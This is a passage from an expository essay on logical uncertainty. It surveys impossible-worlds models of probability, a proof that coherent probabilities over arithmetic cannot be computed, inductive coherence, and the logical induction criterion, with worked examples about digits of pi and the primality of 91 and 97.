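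Schwarz thinks such cases are real but many others are different. For example, a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Schwarz explained this to his ten-year-old daughter, starting from the fact that a number with the digits *a* and *b* is 10*a* + *b*. This equals 9*a* + (*a* + *b*), and 9*a* is divisible by 3, so the number leaves the same remainder as *a* + *b* when divided by 3. The explanation told her nothing new, even about the meanings of words, and only made explicit what she already knew. Chess is an even clearer example because it needn't involve any sentences. A player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves knows how every piece moves, and no single step of the explanation would surprise them.

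Alice is in much the same position. She knows what "digit", "pi" and "7" mean and understands her program, so a friend who talked her through the computation would not be teaching her vocabulary. A defender of Stalnaker can reply that Alice can know what each word means without knowing whether a long sentence is true, because she still has to combine what she knows about the parts. But then her failure to combine what she knows explains her ignorance far more than facts about language do.

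Elga and Rayo face a related objection about the logician Gottlob Frege, who believed that every concept has an extension, the set of things it applies to. Bertrand Russell showed that this leads to a contradiction. Frege's mistake seems to have been about sets, not just about the words for them. Elga and Rayo agree, but reply that a person has a belief if her whole access table disposes her to act and speak as someone with that belief would. The dispositions that go with a mathematical belief are mostly dispositions to use sentences, so the table can represent Frege's belief through what he thought about sentences.

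Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than the appeal to language, because it fits the idea that the chess player has all the information but hasn't put it together. Yet people can usually put together two or three of the relevant facts and act on the result, and fail only when they need seven or eight. Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. Elga and Rayo's model doesn't, because for simplicity they give the agent a perfect memory, and each batch of logical information she encounters immediately spreads to every function in the table. If Alice's nine arguments about the digit worked this way, their results would combine automatically.

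Schwarz concludes that logical ignorance is a problem of access. The agent has to retrieve information in the form a task requires from a store that holds it in many other forms, and this can fail for various reasons. Schwarz is not satisfied with giving credence to impossible worlds either, and is not sure that any simple general model exists.

A theory of access would still need to explain degrees of confidence. In one of Schwarz's own examples, a person is more confident that the 12th digit of pi is greater than 3 than that it is smaller. This is reasonable if she hasn't worked out the digit, because six of the ten digits are greater than 3 and only three are smaller. She is treating all ten as possible and roughly equally likely, and her inability to retrieve the right one doesn't determine those probabilities.

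## Putting probabilities on impossible worlds

In the impossible-worlds model, Alice has ten marked worlds, one for each digit that might be in the 87,653rd place of pi. Suppose each world has a weight of 0.1, and her credence in a sentence is the total weight of the marked worlds where it is true. The axioms are true in all ten worlds and φ is true in one, so her credence is 1 in the axioms and 0.1 in φ. Coherence over arithmetic forbids this combination. The weights are still ordinary probabilities, since none is negative and they add up to 1, even though some of the worlds are impossible.

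Halpern and Pucella study modal models with weights like these. They add statements about probability to the language, such as "the probability that n is prime is 1/3". They consider only the awareness and impossible-worlds models, because belief in the syntactic and algorithmic models doesn't depend on worlds, so weights wouldn't affect it.

### Awareness leaves the laws of probability in place

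Every marked world in an awareness structure is an ordinary world that obeys logic. Logically equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so they have the same probability, and the other laws of probability hold for similar reasons. The awareness set affects only what Alice believes. In her awareness structure, φ is true in the one marked world, so it has probability 1. Leaving φ out of A(w) stops her from believing it but does not change its probability.

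Giving equivalent sentences the same probability is harmless if the number is an objective probability, because equivalent sentences are equally probable. As Halpern and Pucella point out, it is wrong if the number represents Alice's own degree of confidence. Awareness can keep her from believing that two equivalent sentences are equally probable, but she still can't give them different probabilities, or even believe that their probabilities differ.

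Their Theorem 4.1 gives a complete list of laws for awareness structures with probability. In words, they are:

- All the laws of propositional logic and of probability hold.
- If Alice believes X, then X has a probability above 0.
- If her beliefs imply a statement about her probabilities, that statement is true.

The second law is too weak. If Alice believes X, then X is true in every marked world. The weights of those worlds add up to 1, so X must have probability 1. But the listed laws don't rule out her believing X and giving it a probability of 0.5, which cannot happen in any structure.

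### Impossible worlds leave only the bounds

Theorem 4.2 is the counterpart for impossible worlds. The only law of probability that still holds is that every probability lies between 0 and 1. Equivalent sentences can have different probabilities because a world can list one and not the other. The probabilities of φ and ¬φ can add up to more than 1 if a world with positive weight lists both, and to less than 1 if such a world lists neither.

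Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, shows how to build a structure for almost any credences one likes. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in "1 + 1 = 3", 0.5 in "it is raining" and 0.2 in "it is not raining". Four worlds are enough:

| Sentences on the world's list | Weight |
|---|---|
| all three | 0.2 |
| "1 + 1 = 3" and "it is raining" | 0.3 |
| "1 + 1 = 3" only | 0.2 |
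| none | 0.3 |

For each of the three sentences, the weights of the worlds that list it add up to its credence. The same method works for longer lists of sentences. If every world had to be complete, the only further limit on the credences of a sentence and its negation would be that they add up to at least 1. This would rule out the credences of 0.5 and 0.2.

Without probability, all four modal models could represent any finite set of beliefs. The awareness model did this by marking no worlds, but with probability it must mark at least one, because the weights on the worlds have to add up to 1. "The probability of φ is 0.6 and the probability of ¬φ is 0.6" is false in every awareness structure, however many worlds are marked, but true in some impossible-worlds structures. So once probability is in the language, the choice between the awareness and impossible-worlds models affects which states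 of mind a modeller can describe.

According to Theorem 4.2, Alice is also always right about her own probabilities, but this holds only if at least one marked world is ordinary. If every marked world is impossible, all their lists can include "φ has probability 0.9" while the weights give φ a probability of 0.1, so Alice has a false belief about her own credence. This may well be realistic for a bounded agent, but it contradicts the theorem as stated.

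### What the difference means for a bet

In *Impossible states at work*, Cozic (2005) reaches a similar conclusion about awareness by considering choices. The usual decision rules compare what each option would bring about in the states a person considers possible. If a modeller applies such a rule to the marked worlds of an awareness structure, the awareness set has no effect on what the person does. Alice would pay 99 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if φ is true, even though she doesn't believe φ. The modeller could instead invent a rule that depends on which sentences she is aware of, but it is hard to see what that rule would be.

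With impossible worlds, the ordinary decision rules work unchanged. In Cozic's example, someone buying insurance knows the formula for her wealth with and without a disaster but can't calculate the amounts. Each state in the model combines an event (disaster or no disaster) with a table of what each option would leave her with. A state is impossible if its table contains a wrong amount. She can apply any standard decision rule to all these states, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Likewise, Alice can value her ticket at 10 cents by averaging over her ten worlds.

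Impossible worlds also allow for logical learning. Another of Cozic's examples has four ordinary states, one for each combination of sunny or not and windy or not, each with a weight of 1/8. An impossible state, where "it is sunny" is true but "it is sunny or windy" is false, has the remaining 1/2. A person with these weights has a credence of 3/4 in "it is sunny" but only 3/8 in "it is sunny or windy". She then learns that the first implies the second, which rules out the impossible state. Each ordinary state now has a weight of 1/4, so her credence in "it is sunny" falls to 1/2 and her credence in "it is sunny or windy" rises to 3/4. Cozic proves that whenever a person learns that A implies B and removes the states that conflict with it, her credence in A is no higher than her credence in B.

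A modeller can also restore the laws of probability one at a time by restricting the impossible states. If "or" works normally in all of them, the credence in "A or B" is at most the sum of the credences in A and in B. It can still be less than the sum when A and B contradict each other, because both may be true in some impossible state. If "and" works normally too, the credence in "A or B" is always the sum minus the credence in "A and B". *Impossible States at Work*, the published version of Cozic's work, adds a complete set of axioms for these structures.

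### Are 91 and 97 prime?

How orderly the impossible worlds are depends on how they are constructed. Halpern and Pucella start with candidate worlds and discard those that fail a test, which produces very orderly ones. For an agent who wonders which of k numbers are prime, they take 2ᵏ candidates, one for every combination of answers. A candidate can contain wrong answers because its description doesn't include how multiplication works in that world.

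Suppose Alice wonders whether 91 and 97 are prime. There are four candidate worlds, but only one is truly possible, because 91 is 7 × 13 and 97 is prime. She has done no calculation yet, so her test rules out none of them. Halpern and Pucella do not put weights on these worlds, but suppose Alice gives each a weight of 0.25. She then finds that 7 divides 91, and her test rules out the two worlds where 91 is prime. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 gives the last column.

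| World | Truly possible? | Weight at the start | Weight after dividing 91 by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 prime, 97 prime | no | 0.25 | 0 |
| 91 prime, 97 composite | no | 0.25 | 0 |
| 91 composite, 97 prime | yes | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 91 composite, 97 composite | no | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Her credence in "91 is prime" falls from 0.5 to 0, and her credence in "97 is prime" stays at 0.5. Her credence that at least one of the numbers is prime falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

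The four worlds are the rows of a truth table for "91 is prime" and "97 is prime", so each obeys propositional logic. (The formal definition counts a candidate as possible if its list of sentences is consistent. This has to mean consistent with arithmetic, because all four lists are propositionally consistent.) Alice's credences are therefore propositionally coherent before and after the division. Her credences in "91 is prime" and "91 is not prime" add up to 1, and she is certain of every tautology built from the two sentences. She goes wrong only on arithmetic, by giving 0.5 to a claim that the axioms refute.

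Under Theorem 4.2, impossible worlds can break nearly every law of probability, but these four worlds break none of the propositional ones. Alice also satisfies Pettigrew's Personal Probabilism if we take them as her personally possible worlds. But like Garber's approach, these worlds cannot represent a student who is unsure of Peirce's law.

The four worlds are also too coarse to represent most of Alice's work. Before she tries 7, she divides 91 by 2, 3 and 5 and finds no factor. These failures rule out none of the four worlds, so her credences don't change. If she then divides 97 by 2, 3, 5 and 7, the first three failures again change nothing. The fourth proves that 97 is prime, because any composite number below 121 has a prime factor of 7 or less, and her credence that 97 is prime jumps from 0.5 to 1.

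She can avoid this by using a finer set of candidates, with a separate world for each possible smallest prime factor. Each failed division then raises her credence that the number is prime, as with 87,653. Halpern and Pucella's method allows both sets of candidates.

### Sets of worlds that no sentence describes

Orderly worlds avoid a problem that Elliott raises for disorderly ones. Probability theory assigns probabilities to sets of worlds. If a set has a probability, its complement (the set of all other worlds) normally has one too, as does the overlap of any two sets with probabilities. In the example with 91 and 97, these sets all correspond to sentences. For instance, the complement of the set of worlds where "91 is prime" is true is the set where "91 is not prime" is true.

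Suppose instead that every list of sentences counts as a world. Some worlds then list both "it is raining" and "it is not raining", and others list neither. The set of worlds that lack "it is raining" is therefore different from the set of worlds that list "it is not raining". No other sentence describes that set either, because for any two sentences some world lists both. A probability function on this space would assign probabilities to at least as many sets that no sentence describes as sets that some sentence does. Elliott finds this hard to accept as a model of belief, assuming that a sufficiently rich language could express everything a person believes.

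The natural way to give every complement and overlap a sentence is to make "not" and "and" work normally in all the worlds. But then the agent is certain of every tautology that uses only those two words. Since "or" and "if" can be defined from them, this comes close to propositional omniscience.

One could also assign numbers only to the sets that sentences describe. Elliott objects that the weights would then be just a complicated way of listing the agent's credences. In the example with "1 + 1 = 3" and the rain, the weights were worked out from the credences and don't explain why the person has them. Elliott adds that standard theorems for deriving numerical credences from a person's choices, or from her judgements about which things are more likely, rely on complements and overlaps. A modeller who gives up complements and overlaps would need another account of what the numbers mean.

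Elliott prefers to keep the usual possible-worlds model and accept coherence, suspecting that people are closer to coherent than they seem. This view is hard to apply to Alice, who really does not know the digit.

### Credences after n steps

Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents* allows disorderly worlds without restriction, so it places no restrictions on an agent's current credences. Its norms instead apply to the credences she can reach by reasoning.

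They begin with a set of inference rules, which the modeller chooses. A *n-entails* B if the agent can get from A to B by applying the rules at most n times. As with their operator ⟨n⟩ for belief, she reasons by extending the lists of her impossible worlds, and each extended world keeps the weight of the world it came from. Three norms follow as theorems:

- *n-preservation*: if A n-entails B and her credence in A is x, some reasoning of up to n steps gives her a credence of at least x in B.
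- *n-certainty*: if she can prove A from no premises in n steps, some reasoning of up to n steps makes her certain of A.
- *n-conditionality*: if A n-entails B, some reasoning of up to n steps gives her a credence of 1 in B, conditional on A.

We can try them on a short inference. Alice multiplies 7 by 13 in her head and gets 91, but she isn't sure she did it right. She gives a weight of 0.8 to a world whose list contains only "7 × 13 = 91", and a weight of 0.2 to a world whose list contains only "91 is prime". One of her rules leads from "7 × 13 = 91" to "7 divides 91", and another from there to "91 is not prime".

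| Sentence | Credence now | Highest credence after one step | Highest credence after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 13 = 91 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 divides 91 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 91 is not prime | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 91 is prime | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This is an example of n-preservation. "7 × 13 = 91" 2-entails "91 is not prime", so two steps are enough to raise her credence in the conclusion to 0.8. One step is not enough, even though each inference is easy, because n-entailment, unlike ordinary entailment, is not transitive. A can 1-entail B, and B can 1-entail C, without A 1-entailing C.

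To state n-conditionality, Skipper and Bjerring have to redefine conditional credence. The usual formula relies on the credence in "A and B", which makes little sense if a world can list A and B without listing "A and B". They instead divide the weight of the worlds that list both A and B by the weight of the worlds that list B, and Bayes' theorem still follows. Alice's credence in "91 is not prime", given that 7 × 13 = 91, is 0 at the start. After two steps it can be 0.8/0.8 = 1.

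The norms permit some odd states. Suppose a further rule lets Alice write down "91 is prime or 91 is not prime" from no premises. By n-certainty, she can be certain of it after one step. But if she takes that step, her credence in "91 is prime" is still 0.2 and her credence in "91 is not prime" is still 0. She would then sell a one-dollar ticket on "91 is prime" for 20 cents and give away another on "91 is not prime". Exactly one ticket pays, so she loses 80 cents either way, and a bookie can know this without knowing 91's factors. The problem arises because a sentence Alice hasn't reached yet gets a credence of 0, even though she has no settled view about it.

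A more serious limitation is that reasoning never lowers her credence in a sentence about numbers. The lists only grow, as in Bjerring and Skipper's logic of belief, and here the weights are also fixed. In the four-world example, dividing 91 by 7 lowered her credence in "91 is prime" from 0.5 to 0 by removing worlds. Here reasoning cannot remove worlds, so eight failed divisions of 87,653 could not reduce her credence that it is composite.

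Franz Berto and Mark Jago worry that the theory describes what an agent can infer, not what she should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if people are only obliged to do what they can, facts about their abilities at least limit what rationality requires. They also doubt that a formal theory should tell anyone which inferences to make, since a person who drew every conclusion within reach would fill her mind with trivia. This seems right about inferences but is less convincing about credences, because someone who has to price a bet needs one whether or not she reasons further.

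### Any starting weights will do

Alice gave equal weights to her four worlds for 91 and 97. Suppose she had given 0.4 to the world where both are prime, 0.4 to the world where both are composite, and 0.1 to each of the others. She would still start with a credence of 0.5 that each number is prime. But after she divided 91 by 7 and ruled out the worlds where it is prime, the remaining weights would be 0.1 and 0.4, and her credence that 97 is prime would drop to 0.2.

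Those weights would be sensible if she suspected that a friend had picked both numbers from the same list, either of primes or of composites. Otherwise, it is strange for a factor of 91 to count so heavily against 97 being prime. Yet both sets of weights are propositionally coherent, and removing worlds and rescaling works equally well from either. These models, like Personal Probabilism, allow any weights and do not determine which are reasonable. The modeller drew the weights that suited the failed divisions of 87,653 from outside information about arithmetic, namely how common different kinds of number are.

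## Why coherent probabilities over arithmetic cannot be computed

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can compute coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic, however much time and memory it has. So a Bayesian who treats coherence as an ideal cannot say that Alice falls short of it in arithmetic as a whole only because she is slow. Slowness is the only obstacle with the digits of pi, where faster reasoners come closer to coherence and a fast enough computer could settle any digit.

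A proof of this result has to use more than the undecidability of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. No program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, and coherence over PA requires probability 1 for every theorem. But a program can meet that requirement without identifying the theorems, by giving every sentence probability 1. The addition law excludes that program, but a coherent reasoner may still give probability 1 to some sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. The sentences she is certain of therefore needn't be exactly the theorems.

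The "program" in the paper's title is a project of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wanted a logic of inductive reasoning that could guide a learning machine. The logic's language had to be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which Mercier and colleagues take to require at least the language of arithmetic. Its probabilities also had to be accessible, which they take to mean, ideally, computable.

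### Gaifman's condition and the collapse into truth

The laws of probability given so far don't connect the probability of "every number has property F" with the probabilities of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, except that the general claim can't be more probable than any of its instances. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a tighter connection:

P(every number has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)).

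The matching condition for "some number has F" uses "or" in place of "and".

Gaifman's condition is attractive because it lets evidence confirm general claims. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, use the example of numbered ravens. Given that the first n ravens are black, the probability that all are black is P(all are black) divided by P(the first n are black). Under the condition, the denominator shrinks towards P(all are black) as n grows, so the ratio approaches 1, provided that P(all are black) is above 0. A reasoner who treats each raven's colour as the toss of a fair coin stays certain that some raven isn't black, however many black ones she sees.

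In arithmetic the same condition is far too strong. The sentence "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA" expresses that PA is consistent. For each particular number, PA can prove that the number doesn't encode such a proof, so every instance has probability 1, and Gaifman's condition gives the general sentence probability 1 as well. The reasoner must therefore be certain that PA is consistent, although by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem this truth doesn't follow from her axioms.

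This happens with every sentence of arithmetic. Suppose that P gives 1 to whatever holds in all models of PA, that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B cannot both hold in any of them, and that P satisfies Gaifman's condition. P then gives 1 to every sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … and 0 to every sentence that is false of them. The proof works up from simple sentences to complex ones:

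1. PA proves or refutes any sentence that a finite calculation can check, such as "7 × 13 = 91", so P gives it 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Consider "some number has F", where P already matches the truth about each instance. If the sentence is true, some instance has probability 1, so the limit is 1. If it is false, every instance has probability 0, as does every finite "or" of instances, so the limit is 0.
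3. "Every number has F" is the negation of "some number lacks F", so its probability is 1 minus a value that step 2 has settled.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 covers sentences with any number of quantifiers. Nothing is left of P except a list of the arithmetical truths.

Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define that list. If sentences are coded as numbers, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the codes of the true ones, because one could use such a formula to build a sentence that is true exactly when it isn't true. But arithmetic can describe the output of any program. If a program computed P, the formula "P gives 1 to sentence number x" would define truth, which is impossible. Even a machine with an oracle that decides whether any given program halts could not compute P, since arithmetic can describe that machine's output too.

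Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, knew about this obstacle. In their framework, arithmetic is a fixed background, and uncertainty concerns added empirical predicates such as "raven n is black". They call a probability function definable if arithmetic can define its values on claims about particular ravens and on combinations of those claims using "not", "and" and "or". Those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this definition removes the reason for including arithmetic, because the definable part covers no arithmetical claims.

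Mercier and colleagues also argue, incorrectly, that Gaifman's condition follows from the other two laws once every model contains only the ordinary numbers. A reasoner could be certain that some raven is black, but give probability 0 to "raven n is black" for each n. Any finite number of these assignments fit a model with only the ordinary numbers, in which the first black raven comes after all the ravens mentioned. By the compactness theorem, some model with extra, nonstandard numbers then fits them all and satisfies every sentence that holds in all the ordinary models. Giving probability 1 to the sentences true in that model and 0 to the rest obeys the other two laws but breaks Gaifman's condition. The mistake matters little, since Tarski's theorem already applies to any reasoner who gives probability 1 to everything true of the ordinary numbers.

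### Respecting only what Peano arithmetic proves

We can avoid this problem by requiring P to respect what PA proves rather than what is true. P must assign probability 1 to every theorem of PA, and P(A or B) must equal P(A) + P(B) whenever PA proves that A and B are not both true. This requirement is coherence over PA, without Gaifman's condition.

*Logical Induction* (2016) relies on Gaifman's result that coherent probabilities are weighted mixtures of *complete consistent extensions* of PA. Such an extension is a consistent set of sentences that contains every theorem of PA and, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. These sets serve as possible worlds. PA's consistency holds in some and fails in others, so a credence of 0.9 in it is now permissible. Alice's digit is the same in all of them, so she is still omniscient about φ.

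Some of these functions are *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses at each sentence's probability that converge to the right value, though it never indicates when a guess is final. One example comes from going through a list of all the sentences of arithmetic in order, accepting each sentence unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, and otherwise accepting its negation. The result is a complete consistent extension of PA. No program can decide whether a refutation exists, but a program can search for longer each day and accept a sentence provisionally until it finds a refutation. Its verdict on the first sentence changes at most once, and its verdict on each later sentence changes at most once more after the verdicts on all earlier sentences have settled.

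Assigning probability 1 to every sentence in the extension and 0 to every other sentence is coherent but useless as a starting point, because learning something new never changes a credence of 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore mix several extensions that start from different empirical assumptions. The same method works within arithmetic. For example, a mixture can give weight 0.9 to an extension of PA plus the claim that PA is consistent, and weight 0.1 to an extension of PA plus the denial of that claim. Neither starting point is contradictory, by Gödel's theorem, and the mixture gives PA's consistency a credence of 0.9.

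Mercier and colleagues are understandably not satisfied with limit computability. The reasoner does not know at any finite stage how far the current guess is from the final value, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually have some idea of how fast their estimates converge.

### No program can do better

Theorem 6 of the paper shows that this cannot be improved on. The proof uses a computable coherent P to construct a computable, complete, consistent extension of PA, which cannot exist.

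Let s₁, s₂, s₃, … be all the sentences of arithmetic.

1. P(s₁) and P(¬s₁) add up to 1, so at least one of them is above 0. Compute both to more and more decimal places until one is clearly positive, and keep that sentence. Call it t₁.
2. P(t₁ and s₂) and P(t₁ and ¬s₂) add up to P(t₁), which is above 0, so again at least one is positive. Compute until one of them shows it, and keep s₂ or ¬s₂ accordingly.
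3. Go on like this for ever. The sentences kept up to any point have a positive probability of all being true together.

PA cannot refute any finite group of the kept sentences, because coherence would have given that group probability 0. A proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many premises, so the whole infinite collection is consistent with PA. The collection is complete because it contains each sentence or its negation, and it contains every theorem of PA because a theorem's negation has probability 0 and is never kept. A program can generate the collection, since each step ends after a finite time.

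Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can list leaves some sentence undecided. This extension would leave none undecided, so P is not computable.

The procedure runs only until one of two numbers is shown to be positive. It never has to determine whether a probability is exactly 0, which no finite number of decimal places could confirm. Unlike the shortcut, it works regardless of which sentences P assigns probability 1.

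Theorem 6 also rules out programs that approximate each probability only from below, through rising lower bounds such as "at least 0.3". In a coherent function, P(A) = 1 − P(¬A), so a lower bound on P(¬A) gives an upper bound on P(A). A program that approximated the probability of every sentence from below would therefore also approximate it from above, which would make each probability computable.

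The result is about all the sentences of arithmetic together. For any finite set of them, some program contains a table of coherent values, though possibly nobody knows which program. Since a calculation can settle φ, Theorem 6 doesn't explain why Alice doesn't know whether φ is true.

### Earlier probabilities over arithmetic

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) had already described a limit-computable coherent function that is more natural than a mixture of a few hand-picked extensions. Its procedure draws sentences at random, with short ones more likely, and keeps each unless it contradicts those already kept. A sentence's probability is its chance of ending up in the resulting theory. Nobody can run this procedure directly, because consistency is undecidable, but a program can generate many random theories, spending longer each time looking for contradictions. The proportion of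 theories containing the sentence converges to the right probability. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a later version that draws random Turing machines instead of sentences.

Hutter and colleagues wanted general hypotheses to be confirmable, so they kept Gaifman's condition. They list the sentences that have a suitable model, choose one such model for each, and give these models weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. No program can even decide which sentences belong on the list. Hutter and colleagues call the reasoning agent they build from this construction fictitious and leave approximating it as an open problem. If that agent accepts the axioms of arithmetic, its probabilities also collapse into truth.

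Other proposals avoid Theorem 6 by giving up coherence. Gaifman's 2004 paper sketches a way for agents with limited powers of deduction to assign probabilities to arithmetical statements. Paul Christiano's 2014 report on non-omniscience offers a tractable algorithm for sentences of first-order logic, which relaxes the constraints of logical consistency while trying to preserve useful inferences.

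### Which incoherence to accept

Suppose an algorithm revises its credences every day. The credences it would give on any one day form a computable function, so by Theorem 6 they are incoherent over PA. This holds every day, even if the credences converge to coherent ones, as a logical inductor's do.

Mercier and colleagues suggest looking for a middle way with probabilities over impossible worlds. The reasoner would not have to know every theorem. She would only have to satisfy P(B | A, A → B) = 1, so that she concludes B once she has learned A and that A implies B. This resembles Garber's rule K*, but Garber treated each implication as a new basic sentence that the agent could doubt. With the ordinary arrow, the requirement is much stronger than it looks. A reasoner who is certain of A and of A → B must be certain of B, and repeating this step would take her from the logical and arithmetical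 axioms to φ, as in Bjerring and Skipper's argument about trivial consequences. To avoid this, the suggestion needs some limit on the number of steps, like the ones in Bjerring and Skipper's logics.

Another approach requires certainty only about theorems with short proofs, and raises the permitted length each day. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that this lets the reasoner hold any credence in φ until the day she proves or refutes it. Requiring only that credences converge to a coherent limit has the same weakness. Alice could be 99% confident that the digit is a 3 until her program finished, and her credences would still converge.

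Their own proposal constrains whole lists of sentences. A list is an *efficiently computable sequence* if a program can write down its nth member in time polynomial in n. An algorithm is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

- Its credence in a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence in an efficiently computable sequence provably implies the next, its credence on day n in the nth sentence converges.
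- If PA proves, for every n, that exactly one of the nth members of three such sequences is true, its credences in those three on day n add up to 1 in the limit.

For any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, the algorithm's credence on day n in the nth theorem therefore tends to 1, even if the proofs grow too fast for the algorithm to have found them by then. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that inductively coherent algorithms exist and that their credences have a coherent limit.

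The third condition extends from three sequences to any fixed number, so it applies to the ten sequences "the nth digit of pi is a 0", "the nth digit of pi is a 1" and so on. The algorithm's credences in these ten statements on day n must therefore have a sum that approaches 1 as n grows, whether or not it has had time to compute the digit. The three conditions do not require each credence to be 0.1.

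## Logical induction: the criterion and the algorithm

A list of requirements like the three for inductive coherence can always omit one that matters. *Logical Induction* instead uses a single requirement about betting. Alice has to buy and sell bets at prices set by her credences, and she meets the requirement if no bookie with limited computing power can win unlimited money from her while risking only a fixed sum. *Logical Induction* describes a program that does this.

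### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

On each day n = 1, 2, 3, …, Alice gives every sentence X a price Pₙ(X), a rational number from 0 to 1. Like a ticket in the Dutch book argument, a share of X pays $1 if X is true and nothing otherwise, and Alice will buy or sell any number of shares at her price. The sequence of price lists is called a *market*. Some program must be able to compute it, but the program can take as long as it needs for each day's list.

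Explicit prices separate what Alice already believes from what she could work out. Most people know that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but they have to count a much longer row of ones, and it is hard to say whether they knew the answer before counting. We can tell what Alice believed on a given day by looking at the price on her list for that day.

Proofs enter the market through a deductive process, a program that lists more and more theorems of a theory Γ. Dₙ is the finite set of sentences it has listed by day n. In the standard example, Γ is Peano arithmetic and Dₙ contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

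A *world* in this framework is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and follows the truth tables for "not", "and", "or" and "if". The truth tables alone don't restrict equations or sentences that begin with "some number", because both count as basic sentences. Until Dₙ contains enough arithmetic to refute "7 × 13 = 92", some plausible worlds make that equation true. These are impossible worlds, and the deductive process removes them as it lists more theorems.

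### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a rule that produces a *trading strategy* for each day. The strategy lists some sentences and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy, based on the prices up to and including that day. A negative number means selling. The criterion covers only efficiently computable traders, meaning those that produce the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

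Suppose φ costs 40 cents, ψ costs 30 cents, and a trader buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ. It pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so it has spent 60 cents. What its holdings are worth depends on which sentences are true:

| | ψ is true | ψ is false |
|---|---|---|
| φ is true | $0.40 | $2.40 |
| φ is false | −$2.60 | −$0.60 |

In general, the trader's worth in a world W is the sum, over all its trades so far, of

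(number of shares of X) × (W(X) − price of X on the day of the trade),

where W(X) is 1 if X is true in W and 0 if it is false. On day n, only the worlds that are plausible on that day count.

A trader *exploits* a market if there is a fixed limit on its possible losses but none on its possible winnings, counting every day and every world plausible on that day. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The main theorem of *Logical Induction* is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

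A trader can profit from sentences that Γ neither proves nor refutes. Suppose Γ proves "φ or ψ" but settles neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is in Dₙ, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If those prices lasted, the trader could repeat the purchase and exploit the market.

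Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, applies the criterion to programs that can read each other's source code. One such program cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a fixed length limit, that the other will cooperate. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "the other program will cooperate" and revise it while the search for a proof continued.

### How the criterion differs from a ban on Dutch books

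Hacking and Eells wanted a weaker ban on Dutch books. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken it by limiting the bookie's computing power and by counting a betting strategy against the reasoner only if its possible profits have no limit. If Alice prices φ at 10 cents for a day and loses 90 cents to a bookie who has run the program, the loss no longer counts against her. Losing this way on a thousand days wouldn't count against her either.

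But she can't keep the price at 10 cents forever. If she did, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share of φ every day, which doesn't require computing the digit. If φ enters the deductive process on day t, the trader's worst plausible loss before then is 10 cents a day, or less than t/10 dollars in total. From day t on, φ is true in every plausible world, so after n days the trader is ahead by 0.9n dollars.

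The polynomial-time limit on traders matters only for infinite lists of sentences. For any single sentence, some trader's rule already contains the right answer, but no finite rule can contain all the answers for an infinite list unless they follow some pattern.

A trader's task is easier than a Dutch bookie's in one respect, because a Dutch book must make money in every possible world, while a trader may lose money in some worlds as long as its losses are bounded. For example, as the price of an undecided sentence falls, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, one at 25 cents, one at 12.5 cents and so on. It would never spend more than a dollar, but its winnings if the sentence were true would have no limit. An ordinary Dutch book argument does not rule out prices that fall to zero in this way.

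The choice of polynomial time is more convenient than principled. *Logical Induction* notes that the framework would also work with stricter limits, such as time proportional to n². Looser limits make less difference than one might expect. According to a theorem in the post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a logical inductor's prices on certain widely spaced days form a market that even exponential-time traders can't exploit. The spacing helps because a polynomial-time trader has far more time on a late day than on an early one.

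### A list of theorems priced at 80 cents

Suppose a program can quickly write out a list θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … of theorems of Γ that are hard to prove. On each day n, Alice prices θₙ at 0.8. Every share bought at that price will eventually pay a dollar, for a profit of 20 cents.

The obvious strategy is to buy one share of θₙ on day n. Whether a trader exploits the market this way depends on how fast the proofs arrive. If each proof appears ten days after the purchase, the trader never holds more than ten shares in unproved sentences. It then exploits the market, because its profits grow by 20 cents a day while it has at most $8 at risk.

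Suppose instead that the proof of θₙ appears on day 2n. On day 100, the trader owns 100 shares and the deductive process has proved 50 of them, for a profit of $10. The other 50 cost $40. If D₁₀₀ does not rule out that all 50 are false, the trader's worth in the worst plausible world is −$30. By day 1,000 it is −$300. The trader's worst-case losses grow without limit, so it does not exploit the market, even though every share will eventually make money. Each unproved share puts 80 cents at risk, which is as much as the profit from four proved shares.

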